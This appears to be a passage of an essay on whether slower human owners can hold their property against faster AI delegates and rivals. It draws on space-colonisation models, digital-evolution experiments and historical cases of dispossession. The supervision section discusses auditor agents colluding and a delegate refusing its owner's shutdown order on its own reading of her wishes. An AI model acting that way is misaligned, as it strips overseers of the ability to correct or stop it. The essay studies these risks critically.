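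An agreement of this kind won't work with an agent that has locust-like values, meaning that it wants growth and consumption for their own sake. Suppose you and a paperclip maximiser reach a new galaxy at the same time, and either of you could burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. You want to fill the galaxy with happy people and the maximiser wants to fill it with paperclips, so you would both gladly agree not to burn it. A locust would refuse because it wants to burn the galaxy.

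A slow owner's delegate can match the speed of a locust-like rival only by using up the resources its owner had hoped to use. In that case the strategy-stealing assumption fails, even if the delegate is perfectly loyal and as clever as the rival.

Carlsmith admits that he chose the locust because it is the awkward case, and that competition might never produce one. But he argues that an agent doesn't have to be a complete locust to benefit. Any agent that begins to value growth a little for its own sake may gain a little on the others, so selection could gradually push values in that direction. He favours limiting such competition, which could require a frightening amount of central control.

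### The race for the stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out what such a race might look like in space. Colonists send out "seeds", probes that can each found a colony. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star with useful planets. The colony grows for a while and then launches its own seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so the first seed to land at one keeps it.

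The average number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has built up, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the trip. If G is greater than 1, the colonists have something to spare. Some of them could leave a bit earlier with fewer seeds and still have enough survivors to continue. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This goes on until G is exactly 1 at the frontier, where on average only one of all the seeds that a colony launches survives to found another.

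Suppose that a colony can launch 100 seeds after 60 years, that this number doubles with each further decade it waits, and that one seed in 100 survives a trip of 40 years. A lineage that waits a century at each oasis launches 1,600 seeds, founds 16 colonies, and takes 140 years per hop. A lineage that leaves after 60 years founds only one colony but takes 100 years per hop, so it reaches every new oasis first.

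A third lineage does the same but spends a tenth of its resources on art and comfort, so it has to stay about a year and a half longer at each oasis to launch 100 seeds. After 100 hops it is about 150 years late, and someone else has already claimed the star it reaches.

Hanson's frontier colonists will also give up almost anything to make their seeds tougher. If one seed in a trillion survives a trip, halving the danger at every point along the way raises the odds to one in a million. Halving it again raises them to one in a thousand. On average, a thousand of the toughest seeds then yield as many survivors as a trillion plain ones.

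Colonies behind the frontier that keep their ancestors' preferences do little better, because they hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. The trunks stand for resources that yield returns too slowly to interest the leaders, such as the full output of a star, which would take a large engineering project to collect.

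These leftovers could benefit slow owners. Hanson allows for later, slower waves of colonists who might use what the first wave ignored. If both waves start from the same place, one moving at 79% of the first wave's speed covers about half the volume, and one moving at half the speed covers an eighth. A patient group could end up with most of the starlight in the volume it reaches, provided that the first wave moved on and left nobody behind to contest it.

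The model leaves out property rights and other coordination between colonies. In an online exchange in March 1998, Wei Dai asked whether colonists could enforce such rights. Hanson answered that the resources needed to catch anyone who slips ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead, because everyone at the frontier is already travelling as fast as they can sustain. Dai then suggested that pressure for speed might affect large regions only at their borders, leaving the interior undisturbed. Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said someone would have to model it. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

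### Could slow owners keep pace and hold their claims?

Shulman has argued that colonists who want to create good lives would be almost exactly as competitive as "locusts", colonists that only spread, if they waited until the race was over before creating any. Their probes would need a few extra instructions about what to do at the end, which might take up a billionth of a probe's memory and slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, such a probe would fall about a hundredth of a light-year behind a locust, much less than the differences that chance would produce. The race would end before this handicap could build up, because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a few billion light-years out of reach.

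The lineage with art and comfort loses in the earlier example because it uses resources on them while it is still expanding. Shulman's colonists avoid this by waiting, but they need delegates that stay loyal for billions of years unsupervised, and there must be something worth having left at the end. If locusts use up each galaxy as they pass, waiting is useful only where less destructive probes arrive first, or near the end of the race, when using up a galaxy no longer gives anyone much advantage.

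The length of each trip also matters. If the trips in the example took 10,000 years instead of 40, an 18-month delay at each stop would slow the lineage by only 0.015%. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists take short hops over many generations, which gives evolution plenty of time to change them. Colonists who travel very long distances in a single trip would go through few generations, so selection would have less opportunity to change them.

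A slow owner also has to keep what the delegates claim. Some people who think about war in space expect defence to be much easier than attack, because anything sent from another star takes years to arrive and a lot of resources to send. The first to reach a star could then hold it by putting a small fraction of its resources into weapons. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at about 80%, and so expected locusts to destroy only about 20% of the future's value if nobody restrained them. The commenter also pointed out that the most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge an attack, in which case defence would take many more resources. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this kind of war, since nobody has fought one.

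Easy defence would protect existing claims but wouldn't help anyone make new ones, so it would favour whoever owns the most when expansion begins. That could be the slow group if expansion begins soon. The argument also relies on the distances between stars. On Earth, a data centre's rivals are a few milliseconds away, and its owner may share a power grid with them.

### Supervising a faster delegate

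An owner who runs at human speed can't follow what a fast delegate is doing. The table shows how much time passes for the delegate between instructions.

| Owner gives instructions once every | Time for a delegate at 1,000 times human speed | At a million times human speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| Hour | 42 days | 114 years |
| Day | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| Week | 19 years | 19,000 years |

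A delegate that runs at 1,000 times human speed and never rests does 24,000 hours of human work a day. An owner who reads for an hour a day can check very little of it, and the delegate usually chooses which part she sees. She could have a second fast agent audit the first and report only serious disagreements. She would then have far less to read, but the audit works only if the two agents don't collude and she can tell which of them is right.

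An owner falls behind if her delegate has to stop work whenever it needs her permission. If everyone's wealth doubles once a month, but her delegate stops all business for a day each month while she thinks, then after two years she has only 57% as much as a rival whose delegate never stopped. If it stops for an hour a month, she has 98% as much. She can therefore keep a few important decisions for herself without falling far behind, but only if she makes them quickly or the rest of the business continues while she decides.

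The owner has to settle almost everything else in advance. Her instructions would need to cover how much of the returns to pay out, which assets the delegate may never sell, what changes it may make to its own program, and who gives orders if she dies. They would also have to apply to situations she can't imagine, since her delegate might meet a century's worth of new ones in a single morning.

Dai sees a basic conflict between respecting an owner's wishes and competing. A delegate that respects those wishes, including the mistaken ones, will lose to an agent that has no such owner. And the owner can't copy a rival's strategy if it is too subtle for her to understand. Christiano replied that the instruction he has in mind is roughly to earn money and keep the owner in charge of the business and whatever it earns, not "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". The delegate can choose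 a strategy that its owner would never have thought of, as long as it serves what she would want if she understood the situation.

Dai objected that a delegate serving what its owner would want on reflection might refuse to shut down when she tells it to, because it believes that on reflection she would want it to keep running. Christiano thinks a delegate that understands people well enough to follow this debate and is realistic about its own errors should be right on average when it disobeys. That may be true, but a slow owner has no good way to check. The faster the delegate is, the more of its decisions rest on its own guess about what she would say, and the less time she has to correct a bad guess before its effects compound.

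### Institutions that no longer need people

Even if its delegates are obedient, a slow owner relies on companies, courts and governments to uphold its ownership. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of these institutions even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AI seizes power.

Companies replace workers and then managers with AI, so fewer people have a say in what the economy produces. AI produces more of what people read and watch, and culture changes in ways nobody chose. Governments come to rely on AI to run their bureaucracies, and no longer need citizens to work, pay income tax or fight. According to this argument, Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries largely because they needed them. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since companies that need no workers can still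 pay for lobbying.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI models in practice, suggests that people will probably compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against independent AI. If these teams do better than people working alone, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still nominally doing it.

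Some critics answer that most shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing, yet the companies mostly serve them. They add that owners with honest AI advisers would understand more than shareholders do now, and could vote to change anything that was going badly. Defenders of the argument doubt that everyone could own a share of the whole economy, or that states would keep taxing AI for people's benefit.

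*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that this kind of outcome is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since people are selfish and often incompetent, and an aligned AI might give them more effective control over their situation. This argument applies Christiano's hope to whole institutions and has the same weakness, because it depends on people being able to tell that the AI is still aligned after they have stopped making the decisions.

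According to the same critique, people might be able to respond to problems as they emerge. Whether they could depends on the speed of change. A parliament that takes two years to pass a law is quick enough if the economy grows by a few per cent in that time. Hanson's em economy doubles every month, so it would be about 17 million times larger by the time the law passed.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against technologies that threatened them, and the expectation of powerful AI could cause conflict long before it arrives. The objection seems right for the next few years. But strikes, boycotts and votes work because somebody needs the workers, customers or voters.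 Slow owners therefore have the most power to resist before their labour loses its value, when many may not yet see a reason to.

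## Experiments: what self-copying programs do to slower rivals

Researchers have run many competitions between simple replicators, though nobody can yet run one between emulations and faster agents. A replicator is anything that copies itself and passes its traits to the copies. The experiments used strands of RNA competing for raw material, or short computer programs competing for processor time. The faster copier usually won, but slower types survived often enough to give some idea of what can protect them.

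### RNA with nothing to do but multiply

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its RNA carries instructions for a protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman put this RNA in a test tube with ready-made enzyme and RNA building blocks. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They made 74 such transfers, shortening the wait in stages to five minutes, so the strands that were copied fastest were the most likely to be in the next sample.

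After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length and was multiplying 15 times as fast, mostly because it was shorter. The enzyme produced 2.6 times as much RNA by weight in the same time, and each strand was 17% as long as the original, so it made about 15 times as many strands.

The design was harsh on slow types. Each sample was about a twelfth of the tube, so a type had to multiply more than twelvefold between transfers to keep up its numbers. A type that stopped copying would have shrunk to less than a billionth of its original number within nine transfers, so it couldn't have survived as a small, stable minority, as Bostrom's diluted agents might. Each type lost about eleven-twelfths of its copies every 20 minutes, and a person who owns a data centre faces no such regular loss.

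The RNA lost only the parts it didn't need in the test tube. In nature, a strand dies out if it can't make a coat and its part of the copying enzyme, but Mills and colleagues supplied the enzyme, and no strand needed a coat. The short strands kept whatever the enzyme needs to recognise and copy them. The enzyme can't make complete copies of random fragments of the same RNA.

*Technology will destroy human nature* applies this result to people. Sotala argues that once technology removes the constraints that make human traits useful, those who shed the traits will outcompete those who keep them. The AI agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market lost accuracy in much this way when wrong answers carried no penalty. But the comparison applies only to traits that use resources and bring none in. If owners or customers go on paying for curiosity or humour, those traits may survive, like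 the part of the RNA that the enzyme recognises.

### Tierra: parasites, resistance and the rules for sharing a processor

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself. Ray, a biologist, released it into Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. The programs in Tierra take turns on the processor. When the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, beginning with the oldest and those that have made the most errors. Tierra flips a random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that a program copies, so roughly one in every 12 to 31 copies of the original program contains a mistake.

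About 375 copies of the ancestor soon filled the memory, and then shorter programs appeared. In one case, a single flipped bit caused a program to measure its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80. Its offspring contained only the first 45, which didn't include the copying routine. Tierra lets programs read and run each other's code but not overwrite it, so the short program could reproduce as a parasite by running the copying routine of any full-length host nearby.

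The parasites had an advantage only while they were fairly rare. As they multiplied, hosts became scarce, and most parasites were too far from a host to reproduce. These parasites made errors, the reaper deleted them, and the hosts recovered. With mutation turned off, the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

In runs where evolution continued, some hosts of 79 instructions became resistant to the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance. Other hosts evolved into "hyper-parasites". When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine took control of the parasite's processor time and used it to copy the hyper-parasite instead. Hyper-parasites were as long as the original ancestor, yet they drove the much shorter parasites to extinction. The parasites were fast only because they relied on other programs' code, which left them open to this attack.

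The winning programs then got shorter too. Some 61-instruction programs saved space by relying on similar neighbours to pass control back to them. Cheats of only 27 instructions then got between these neighbours and captured the control they were passing. The smallest program to emerge had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger.

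Ray also ran contests between hosts of different lengths, without parasites or mutation, and found that programs with a small disadvantage could last much longer than those with a large one. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted in a stable cycle. A program of 93 instructions died out when competing with the 79-instruction program, after about six million instructions of processor time. A badly designed program of 89 instructions, which needed about 40% more steps than normal to make each copy, died out in less than one million.

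Whether short programs outcompeted longer ones in Tierra depended heavily on how it divided the processor's time. If every program gets an equal turn, one with 40 instructions can copy itself about twice as often as one with 80, but this advantage disappears if turns are proportional to length. Under the proportional rule, programs stayed about 80 instructions long while the processor executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million. When Ray gave longer programs more than proportional turns, one run produced programs of over 23,000 instructions.

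### Survival of the flattest

In 2001 Claus Wilke, Christoph Adami and three colleagues published an experiment in which slower copiers won without any special allocation of processor time. They used Avida, a system similar to Tierra in which each program has its own private memory. According to Caltech, the researchers evolved two strains from each of 40 different ancestors for 1,000 generations. Conditions were the same for both strains, except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other.

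In 12 of the 40 pairs, the strain from the low-mutation environment copied itself at least 1.5 times as fast as its partner, and in two of these more than ten times as fast. The researchers then had the two strains in each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the faster strain won when mutations were rare, but the slower strain drove it to extinction when mutations were common enough.

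Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain this with a simple product:

growth rate = copying speed × fraction of copies that work.

Suppose strain A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as strain B. One in ten mutated copies of A works, and one in five mutated copies of B works. If a fraction m of each strain's copies are mutated, A grows at 1.5 × (1 − 0.9m) and B at 1 − 0.8m.

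| Copies with a mutation | Growth of fast strain A | Growth of slow strain B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.50 | 1.00 | A |
| Half | 0.83 | 0.60 | A |
| Nine in ten | 0.285 | 0.280 | A, barely |
| All | 0.15 | 0.20 | B |

The name "survival of the flattest" comes from picturing fitness as a landscape. Strain A sits on a high, narrow peak, where almost any mutation sharply lowers fitness, and strain B sits on a lower, flatter one. When mutations are frequent, most of A's descendants end up on the slopes, while B's stay close to the top. Selection still favours the strain with the highest growth rate, but that rate now depends on robustness to mutation as well as copying speed, so *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* recommends against treating the flattest as the opposite of the fittest.

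How much mutation does a slow strain need? Let μ be the average number of mutations per copy and α the fraction of mutations that are fatal. About e^(−αμ) of the copies then work, and the slow strain wins if

μ > ln(A's speed / B's speed) / (α_A − α_B).

In an example from Wilke and Adami, strain A copies itself 10% faster than strain B but is more sensitive to mutations (α is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B), and B wins above 0.48 mutations per copy. Against a rival that copies itself 1,000 times as fast, the slow strain can win only if fewer than one in 1,000 of the rival's copies work. Even if every mutation were fatal to the rival and none harmed the slow strain, this would require an average of 6.9 mutations per copy.

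Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) repeated the Avida contests in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* and confirmed the effect, but found it usually required more mutation. In the original runs, the slow strain took over at an average of 1.4 mutations per copy. The average rose to 2.0 when Comas and colleagues used new random starting conditions for each contest, and one pair of strains no longer showed a clear pattern. They doubted that the effect would occur in natural virus populations, because RNA viruses tend to have about one mutation per copy or fewer.

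A slower-copying population of real viruses can beat a faster one if researchers raise the mutation rate. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, compared two populations of an animal virus. They estimated that the average harmful mutation reduced fitness by 44% in the faster population and by only 6% in the slower one. The faster population won under normal conditions but lost when the dose of a mutation-causing drug was high enough. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* reports a similar reversal in viroids, tiny infectious RNAs that live in plants, when researchers exposed the plants to ultraviolet light.

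Robustness doesn't guarantee success, though. In simulations described in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, flat-peak populations lost all but one of their contests against steep-peak populations that copied themselves about as fast overall. The exception was a contest against a steep-peak population already close to the highest mutation rate it could survive.

These experiments give little reason to expect slow minds to survive competition with software, because software can copy itself almost perfectly. When μ is near zero, the faster copier wins. A fast lineage that suffered from copying errors could also start checking its copies. Sanjuán and colleagues mention that poliovirus treated with the drug ribavirin evolved more accurate copying, and a programmer could deliberately make the same improvement in software.

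The product of speed and reliability may matter more when lineages redesign themselves. Suppose a fast lineage makes ten new versions a year but only one in 20 works, while a slow lineage makes one a year that works nine times out of ten. The fast lineage gets 0.5 working versions a year and the slow one 0.9. But the fast lineage could test each design once and make a million exact copies of the one that worked. It would lose this advantage only if the faults appeared after the copies were in use, as they might with a subtle change in values.

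### Slower types with a resource of their own

In ecology, if two types depend on exactly the same resource, the one that uses it better normally eliminates the other. Several types can coexist if different resources limit them, because each type then slows its own growth more than it slows the others'.

Chow, Wilke and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, using populations of a fixed size and a steady inflow of mixed resources. The populations split into several types even though the environment was the same everywhere. As a type became common, it used up the resource it relied on, which gave an advantage to rare types that used other resources. The number of types was highest at intermediate resource levels. Chow argues in a thesis, *Speciation in Digital Organisms*, that several limited resources can be enough to make a population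 diversify.

In a hypothetical example, Avida-like programs get processor time by doing either of two tasks. Each task provides 1,000 units a round, divided equally among the programs that do it. Fast programs can do only the first task. Slow programs can do only the second, and need ten times as much processor time to make a copy. The population settles at ten fast programs for every slow one, because each program then copies itself equally often. Slow programs are then about 9% of the population but use half of the processor time.

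In this example, copying speed affects how many slow programs there are but not how much processor time they have. Their share is as large as the reward for the task that only they can do, so it shrinks if the reward does. They could lose it all if a fast program learned to do that task. A law that reserved certain work for slow minds would create a similar niche, but fast agents would have a reason to get around it.

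Parasites can also help weaker types survive. Ray put host programs of 20 different lengths into Tierra without mutation, and only eight lengths were left after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite, 15 of the host lengths survived along with it. Distance from parasites may have protected some hosts, because a parasite can use a host's copying routine only if it finds one within a limited stretch of memory, usually 200 to 400 instructions.

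But a niche can last longer than the type that occupies it. *Evolving ecosystems can change more than previously thought* (2013) describes Avida ecosystems that evolved for about 60,000 generations, long enough to look stable. After about 60,000 more generations, the species in them had changed drastically. Human-descended minds with a niche in a fast economy, for example as entertainers, could still lose it to software that did the job better.

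### Copiers from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's first replicator himself, but replicators can also appear without a designer. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the computer scientist John Koza found self-copying programs by random search among programs in the language Lisp. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled several simple computing environments with random programs that couldn't copy themselves. The programs interacted and could modify themselves and each other. They weren't scored or rewarded for anything, yet self-replicators tended to arise, even in some runs with no background mutation.

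In an environment like this, programs reproduce by rewriting others, so any copier that reaches an inactive program can turn it into another copy of itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also found that more complex behaviour kept emerging after the first replicators appeared. Their result weakens the argument that programs will compete for hardware only if somebody builds them to. However, these environments let programs rewrite each other freely, which data centre operators try hard to prevent.

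### Language models that evolve fighting programs

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share one block of memory, typically 8,000 cells, and try to make each other crash. A warrior can copy itself around the memory, scatter fatal instructions or search for its enemies before attacking. In 1991 Ray thought such programs were unlikely to evolve, because almost any random change would break ordinary machine code. Later researchers evolved warriors by random mutation, but mostly in small memories.

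In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, propose the changes instead. For each of 294 human-written warriors, they ran 1,000 steps of evolution to find a program that could beat it. Collectively, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96% of the human-written ones. A single program that the model wrote without selection beat 1.7% on average. The human-written warriors never changed, so the experiment resembles a contest between a lineage that adapts and one that has stopped adapting.

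Most of the evolved programs were specialists, and on average each could beat or tie only 28% of the human-written warriors. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran 96 lineages in which every new warrior had to fight its predecessors. These lineages gradually got better at beating human-written warriors they had never met. A program that didn't change was therefore more likely to lose as time went on, even if no rival had trained specifically against it.

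The 96 lineages also became slightly more alike in how they performed against different opponents, while their code remained as varied as before. Competition was acting on the programs' behavior, regardless of the code that produced it. This fits the idea that agents with different values could survive by copying the same strategy, but the support is weak because the lineages evolved separately and the convergence appeared only in averages over many runs.

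A weak type can sometimes survive because its strongest enemy has an enemy of its own, as in rock-paper-scissors. Warriors that trained only against the latest champion formed many such cycles. Training against up to ten earlier champions reduced the number of cycles by 77%. If fast agents remember how to beat their old rivals, slow ones will have fewer chances to survive this way.

Diversity still helped the search. Kumar and colleagues grouped warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and a new warrior could replace only one in the same group. When the researchers removed the groups and made every warrior compete for one place, the search found weaker warriors. Programs that would have lost an open contest had been useful starting points for better ones. A fast economy might keep some slow minds for the same reason, but it would need only enough of them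 to supply new ideas.

### Worlds without owners or contracts

In Tierra, a program can get more memory directly by copying itself faster. The memory is always nearly full, so new programs displace old ones. A program can't save processor time, lend it to a faster program, pay to keep its space or leave that space to its offspring. If programs could keep their space until they chose to sell it, a fast copier would fill whatever it owned and then have to stop or buy more.

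Tierra has one rule that resembles a property right. Each program has the sole right to write in its own block of memory until it dies, so parasites can use a host's code but can't destroy it. In Core War, which has no such rule, warriors kill each other by overwriting code. Tierra's rule doesn't stop faster types from spreading, but it gives slower ones time to evolve resistance.

Programs in these systems can cooperate without contracts. Ray split the 80-instruction ancestor into two programs, which formed a stable partnership because neither could reproduce without the other's code. A slow owner who rents hardware to fast tenants has some of the same security as long as the tenants can't build their own. The 61-instruction cooperators were less secure because they couldn't exclude or punish the cheats.

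The programs also lack foresight. Two Tierra communities died out after their programs grew much longer while the error rate per instruction stayed the same. Ray suspected the programs had become too long to copy accurately. Agents that foresaw this would have stopped growing or checked their copies. Slow owners with foresight could buy hardware before they fell behind, but fast agents could also plan how to take it from them.

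Tierra's programs also can't rewrite the reaper or change how Tierra divides the processor's time, because these rules are part of a simulator that the programs can't reach. A slow owner of computation, by contrast, would depend on courts, police and data-centre operators, and fast agents could persuade them, replace them or be hired to do their work.

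## Observation: what happened to slower owners in history and in markets

Many groups of people have owned something valuable while others around them gained in numbers, money or military strength, and some have lived off their property for decades while other people did the work. None has yet had to defend its property against minds that think faster. In these cases, unlike in Tierra, somebody could always change the law, and the outcome depended heavily on who that was.

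### Land lost under the Dawes Act

In 1887 Native Americans held about 138 million acres of land in the United States. That year Congress passed the General Allotment Act, or Dawes Act, which let the president divide reservations into plots for individuals and families, usually of 40 to 160 acres. When the policy ended in 1934, Native Americans held about 48 million acres. Their holdings had shrunk by an average of 2.2% a year for 47 years, so they lost land outright and not just their share of a growing total.

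The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* separates the losses by cause. About 60 million acres never reached an individual owner. Once the government had set aside enough land for the plots, it treated the rest of a reservation, often including the most productive land, as "surplus" and passed it to settlers and companies. According to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a training page for US officials, tribes received payment for some of this land, while the government opened the rest to homesteaders. About two-thirds of the total loss therefore had nothing to do with how well the owners farmed or invested.

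Owners lost another 27 million acres after allotment, through sales and unpaid taxes. At first the government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it and the state couldn't tax it. Congress then weakened this protection. A 1902 law let heirs sell inherited plots. The Burke Act of 1906 let the secretary of the interior declare an owner "competent" and issue a fee patent, which gave them full title whether or not they wanted it. The owner could then sell or mortgage the land, and had to pay tax on it.

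McMillen (2025), in *I Didn’t Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, reports that the government issued more than 32,000 fee patents between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres, and imposed about 10,000 of them without the recipients' consent. A Kiowa woman named Tsomah described the result in 1928. Her family owed tax on the land and could not pay it, so they had to sell. Others mortgaged their land to pay the tax, fell behind on the mortgage and lost the land anyway.

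This can happen to any owner whose property brings in little cash. Suppose a plot is worth $2,000, the tax is 2% a year, and the family makes $20 a year from selling what it grows. The tax is $40, so the family has to find another $20 every year. A boom nearby increases the shortfall by raising the plot's taxable value without raising the family's income. A person who owned a house on a good site for a data centre could have the same problem in a fast economy.

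Force and taxes don't explain all of the losses, because many of the owners who lost their land had asked for the right to sell it. In the first two years after the Burke Act, the government approved nearly every application for a patent, which gave owners that right, and by 1908 it had found that 60% of the people with patents no longer had their land. An official at the Crow Creek reservation said in 1912 that asking for a patent was evidence of incompetence, since an owner could use the land just as well while it was in trust and paid no tax on it. But in 1909 a commission on the Omaha reservation issued patents to people who had protested against them and to people who couldn't read English. McMillen writes that the Omaha lost 95% of their land.

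Three members of the Coeur d'Alene tribe refused to accept their patents or pay the tax. In 1923 a federal appeals court largely agreed with them that freedom from tax during the trust period was a property right, which the government couldn't remove without consent. But the Indian Office decided that anyone who had accepted a patent and then sold or mortgaged the land had consented. Most of the victims had done that, so the ruling did little for them.

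### When owners can't sell

Many tribes had rules against selling land to outsiders long before the Dawes Act. *How US Allotment Policy Devastated Native Lands*, from the Native American news organisation ICT, explains that members could trade rights to use land among themselves, but the nation held the land. In the 1830s the Creek and Cherokee passed explicit laws against unauthorised sales, and tribal authorities executed some prominent leaders for breaking them. Allotment removed this protection by dividing land the nation wouldn't sell among thousands of individual owners who might sell it.

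In 1934 Congress extended the trust on the remaining plots indefinitely. The pattern of ownership has barely changed since, according to UCLA Anderson Review. However, owners can't borrow against trust plots, because banks won't lend against land they can't seize. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) used satellite images to compare trust plots with neighbouring plots that owners could sell. The saleable plots were 13% more likely to be developed and had 35% more land under cultivation.

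A ban on sales works better for land than it would for computers. The amount of land hardly changes, so a group that keeps its acres keeps its share. If a group kept a fixed number of machines while the total doubled ten times, it would end up with about a thousandth of its original share. The machines would also wear out. To hold its share of computation, the group would have to keep selling old assets and buying new ones without letting anyone spend the proceeds.

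English landowners had a legal arrangement close to this. Under a strict settlement, an heir received the income from an estate but couldn't sell the land. From 1882 the law let heirs sell settled land as long as the money stayed in the settlement, where trustees could reinvest it. Native American trust land also had a trustee, but that trustee was a government that wanted to transfer the land to other people.

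### The British peerage

The British aristocracy lost much of its share even though no one seized its estates. Cheap imported grain drove down farm prices and rents from the 1870s, and some landowners' farm incomes fell by half. The government introduced modern death duties in 1894 with a top rate of 8%. That rate rose to 40% by 1920 and peaked at 80% after the Second World War. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* became the standard account of a landed class that couldn't adapt.

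Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, checked this account against probate records, which list the wealth people leave at death. They found that the decline began only after the First World War, some 40 years after rents started to fall, and that peers' wealth had no link to the price of farmland. Peers' fortunes declined along with those of other rich people. The richest 1% of Britons owned about 70% of the country's private wealth at the start of the 20th century, but less than 20% by the 1980s.

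The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* gives averages from the same kind of records, in today's money. The average peer left more than £20 million in the early 20th century, about £5 million after the Second World War, and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. That keeps the average peer among the richest 1%, but the country as a whole got much richer over the same period. If total wealth grew at 2% a year for a century and the number of peers didn't change, a fall from £20 million to £15 million each would have cut their combined share by about 90%. This is the kind of dilution Bostrom described.

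Death duties ought to have done more damage than that. If an estate passes to an heir every 30 years, a tax of 8% each time slows the family's growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, a tax of 40% by 1.7 points and a tax of 80% by 5.4 points. Few fortunes could survive the 80% rate for long. Bond and Morton conclude that avoidance explains much of the apparent effect of the tax. Families gave property away early or put it into trusts, which probate records leave out, so they were richer than the averages suggest. An AI or an emulation that could run indefinitely would never pay inheritance tax, because the tax is due only when an owner dies. In a mixed economy, the tax would therefore mostly reduce the share of biological people.

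The peers' political power fell further than their wealth, and kept falling while their wealth recovered. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws. According to the House of Lords Library, a 1999 act removed most hereditary peers from the chamber, leaving up to 92, and an act that received royal assent on 18 March 2026 ended the remaining hereditary peers' right to sit there.

A group can apparently lose control of the state and stay rich. One likely reason is that the peers owned the same kinds of things as other rich people, under the same laws. Confiscating dukes' shares would have frightened every other shareholder. The Burke Act, by contrast, applied only to Native Americans, so settlers who voted to take their land had no reason to fear losing their own.

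Peers also joined the people who were overtaking them by becoming company directors, buying shares and marrying the daughters of industrialists. A slow mind can buy shares too, but it can't form family ties with the trading programs that overtake it.

### Florentine families after six centuries

In 1427 the city of Florence surveyed the property of about 10,000 families. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched these families' surnames with the city's tax records for 2011. They found about 800 of the surnames, belonging to 52,000 taxpayers, and asked whether people whose likely ancestors were rich in 1427 are richer than their neighbours today.

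Descendants of families that were rich in 1427 are still slightly richer than others. People whose surname was at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 now earn about 5% more than people whose surname was at the 10th percentile. The same comparison for wealth gives a difference of 12%. Descendants of the upper class are also less likely than others to end up near the bottom, and some families are still unusually common in their ancestors' professions, such as law and banking.

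Economists were surprised that any advantage remained. If each generation kept half of its parents' proportional advantage in earnings, about a millionth of it would remain after 20 generations. In Florence, about 4% remained. Barone and Mocetti think one reason is that social mobility was much lower in the 15th century than it is now.

For the question of shares, though, 4% is very low, because a family that had kept its share would still have its whole lead. Florentine families that earned ten times as much as their neighbours in 1427 have descendants who earn only about 10% more than their neighbours' descendants. These families lost nearly all of their advantage, even though the people they lost it to were no faster than they were.

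Much of this dilution comes from how people reproduce. An estate divides among children, who marry into other families, and a person's family tree has about a million places for ancestors 20 generations back. A surname follows only one of those lines, and the researchers can't be sure that everyone with a Florentine surname descends from the family that had it in 1427. A clan of ems that copied itself exactly would not dilute its property through marriage, and a trust with one permanent purpose would have no heirs to divide its assets. Slow lineages could therefore last longer than the Florentine families did, but fast lineages could use the same methods.

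### Living on other people's work in Qatar

The Gulf states may be the closest existing case to people living on the work of machines. Their citizens live largely on oil and gas income while migrants do most of the work. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) uses Qatar as a model for a fully automated world. Migrants make up roughly 94% of Qatar's workforce. Citizens can retire at 50 with a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month, and most state benefits go only to them.

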